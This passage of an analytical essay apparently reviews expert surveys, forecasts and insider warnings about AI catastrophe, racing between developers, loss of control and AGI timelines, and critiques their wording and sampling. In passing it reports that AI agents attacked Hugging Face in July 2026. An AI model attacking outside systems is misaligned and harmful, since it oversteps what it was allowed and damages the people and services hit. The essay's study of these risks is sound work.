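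To qualify, an expert needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. The researchers emailed people from a database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, recruited through professional networks and let experts volunteer. Of the 826 people they invited from the database or on a colleague's suggestion, 163 completed the survey. Across all recruitment routes, 214 of the 272 experts finished all three rounds.

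One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", meaning a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), for the five years to September 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

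| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | below 3.44 | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |

Competition tied for the highest severity, although four other risks had a slightly higher chance of catastrophe. But when all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 27 percent, and competition was not among the top five.

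"Pragmatic mitigations" meant cost-effective efforts by companies and governments. Experts thought these would cut the chance of catastrophe from competition by more than half, a larger reduction than for the other risks in the table. That suggests they think policy can change racing. But the description was deliberately short, so one expert may have imagined a binding limit on the pace of AI development and another a few reporting rules.

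In their written comments, experts named race pressure and first-mover advantages as causes of the most severe risks. One wrote that AI developers are often best placed to capture AI's benefits, "creating self-reinforcing dynamics that are difficult to reverse". This resembles Aguirre's loop, in which product success attracts investment and investment leads to more product success, though the expert was explaining why power would stay concentrated.

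Experts largely agreed that general-purpose AI developers and governments bear the most responsibility for dealing with these risks. They disagreed sharply about how likely a catastrophe was. The panel's average estimate for competition had a 95 percent confidence interval of 12.0 to 21.6 percent, but individual answers varied much more.

The study is weaker evidence about the race argument than the ranking suggests. Its definition assumes that competition makes unsafe releases more likely, so the experts judged how much harm this would do, not whether it happens. A cyberattack could also cost $100 billion while people remained fully in control of their AI systems. The ratings are not independent of the research on races and remedies either, because many panellists are co-authors of the study, and the co-authors include Trout, who proposed compulsory catastrophe insurance, and Han, who helped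 run the race experiment with online volunteers.

### The chance of catastrophe

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its latest results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but collected the answers in December 2024. Grace has argued publicly for slowing AI down.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes a survey that AI Impacts sent to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier, and the mean was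 18.3 percent. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that the middle half of the answers ran from 1 to 25 percent and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a recent round that asked for the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, dates this question to late spring 2026. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the experts put the chance at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050.

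| | AI Impacts | Saeri and colleagues | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers collected | December 2024 | September to November 2025 | Late spring 2026 |
| Who answered | Authors at leading AI venues | Specialists in AI risk | AI experts on a standing panel |
| Outcome | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Over a million deaths, $100 billion lost, or similar | AI kills over 10% of humanity |
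| Deadline | None | 2030 | 2030 and 2050 |
| Answer | Median 10% | Mean 16.6%, from competition | 0.3% and 2% |

A tenth of humanity is about 830 million people, more than 800 times the death toll that counts as catastrophic in the Delphi study. AI Impacts' question also covers a future in which everyone survives but people permanently lose power, which comes closest to loss of control. None of the three groups of experts was asked how likely a catastrophe would be if companies stopped racing, so their answers can't show how much of the danger they attribute to the race. All three groups also answered before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

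### How wording and self-selection change the answers

Small changes in the wording of a survey question can affect the answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the previous AI Impacts survey, in which some researchers were asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Their median estimate was 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for AI advances in general. A disaster from one cause can't be more likely than a disaster from any cause, so the mention of control probably raised the estimates. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* had criticized the survey's framing of its extinction question.

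Self-selection can matter even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people who came to an event on the subject at Harvard nearly the same question. Before the event began, their average answer was 50.5 percent, about three times the average among AI researchers. AI Impacts chose whom to invite to its survey, which limits self-selection, but nine in ten of those invited did not reply. Its sample probably also has too few people from frontier developers, because those companies now publish less at the venues it used to find participants.

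Forecasts also depend on what people expect governments to do, as one of Hanania's readers pointed out. Suppose a researcher thinks the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent if companies keep racing and 5 percent under a common rule, and thinks such a rule is 80 percent likely. Their overall forecast would be 14 percent. A low forecast can therefore come from someone who thinks the race is very dangerous but expects governments to stop it.

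Researchers who are concerned about extinction do not always support slowing down. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. Thirty-four percent chose a faster pace, 29 percent the current one and 34 percent a slower one. Opinion may have shifted by November 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. But the two surveys used different questions, so the events of 2026 may explain only part of the difference.

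### When advanced AI will arrive

AI Impacts also asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave this an even chance of happening by 2042, five years earlier than in the previous survey. But when the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, so the 56-year gap is a reason not to take either date very literally.

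The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a separate round on AGI. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree, at some point before 2100, that AGI existed. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These questions ask for predictions of the panel's future opinion, and the answers are easy to misreport. *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute corrected its account of an earlier answer after a reader noticed it had presented such a prediction as an ordinary probability.

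The date AGI arrives matters to the race argument only because it limits how long researchers have to solve alignment. Whether people expect AGI in 2030 or 2070, they can think it will be safe or that it will kill everyone. An early date is dangerous if safety research needs more time.

The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. If so, developers may have less time for alignment than the panel assumes, which is a reason to raise its 0.3 percent estimate somewhat. But forecasting test scores is a different skill from forecasting whether people will lose control of AI, and it is nearly impossible to build a good track record at the second. Suppose one forecaster gives catastrophe a 1 percent chance by 2030 and another gives it 20 percent. If 2030 passes safely, the first will have given that outcome a 99 percent chance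 and the second 80 percent, so the result will barely help show who is the better forecaster.

### What employees say about the race

Employees of AI companies can describe the pressure inside them. In July 2026, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". In *Import AI 467*, Clark counts about 1,337 signatories, including co-founders and chief scientists of three frontier developers. Clark co-founded Anthropic, whose chief executive signed the statement.

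The statement warns that automated AI research could outpace people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It says each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for setting a deliberate pace, but they did not ask for or promise an immediate slowdown.

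This is good evidence for the premise about rivalry, because some of the people who feel the pressure set their companies' schedules. It is also convenient for executives to say, since it explains why they keep building a technology they fear. OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed some of their work unilaterally within months, so the pressure could be resisted. The statement doesn't mention revenue, so it doesn't directly support the claim that the rewards themselves drive developers on.

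Jacob Coxon spent three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) dates his resignation to 8 September 2026. When he resigned, he said that neither company was acting responsibly and that executives expressed fears in private that they toned down for the press, according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

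He explained the two companies' behaviour differently. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas people at Anthropic understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first". If he is right, convincing OpenAI's staff of the danger might not be enough, since they could keep racing anyway, as Anthropic's staff do. NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested. Giving up that money makes it more likely that he meant what he said, but it doesn't show that he is right about the danger.

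Other insiders then attached numbers to the danger. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several of them:

- Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10 percent.
- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50 percent, without a deadline.
- Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years, if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown.

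*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" but gave no number. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10 percent risk within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but added that nobody knows how to make such an estimate.

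### How much insiders know

Coxon and the signatories could see how competition affected deadlines and decisions. They could not similarly observe what a superintelligence would do, so their jobs give them less of an advantage over outside researchers on that question.

People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to join a safety team, sign a statement or resign in public than colleagues who see no danger, so public warnings may not represent what researchers in general believe. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) partly avoids this problem by reporting interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers that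 it would lead to explosive growth. This may be because company researchers know more about unreleased systems, or because people who expect explosive growth prefer to work where they think it will happen.

Some experts reject the predictions altogether. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, shares Barnett and colleagues' objection that the predictions can't be disproved. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts one proposed route to extinction. He says that making a working virus requires the right ingredients, temperature and order of steps, and that a single mistake usually ruins it. His objection applies to a moderately capable system, but Yudkowsky and Soares worry about one that would be much better at biology than he is.

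*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026) objects more broadly that these probabilities come from no validated model and make guesses look like measurements. One of its authors advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and thinks forecasts of other AI developments are valuable. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) likewise compares giving such a probability to making up a number.

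Even so, the lowest estimate, which most of these experts would consider optimistic, may be high enough to stop a developer that counted everyone's losses. In the simplified ladder, a developer with $250 billion that counted the deaths of all Americans as its own loss would continue only if the next step carried less than about a one in 3,400 chance of disaster. The institute's estimate of 0.3 percent by 2030, spread evenly over five generations of models, is about one in 1,700 for each, or about twice that limit. This comparison ignores the benefits AI might bring to other people, which could justify some risk.
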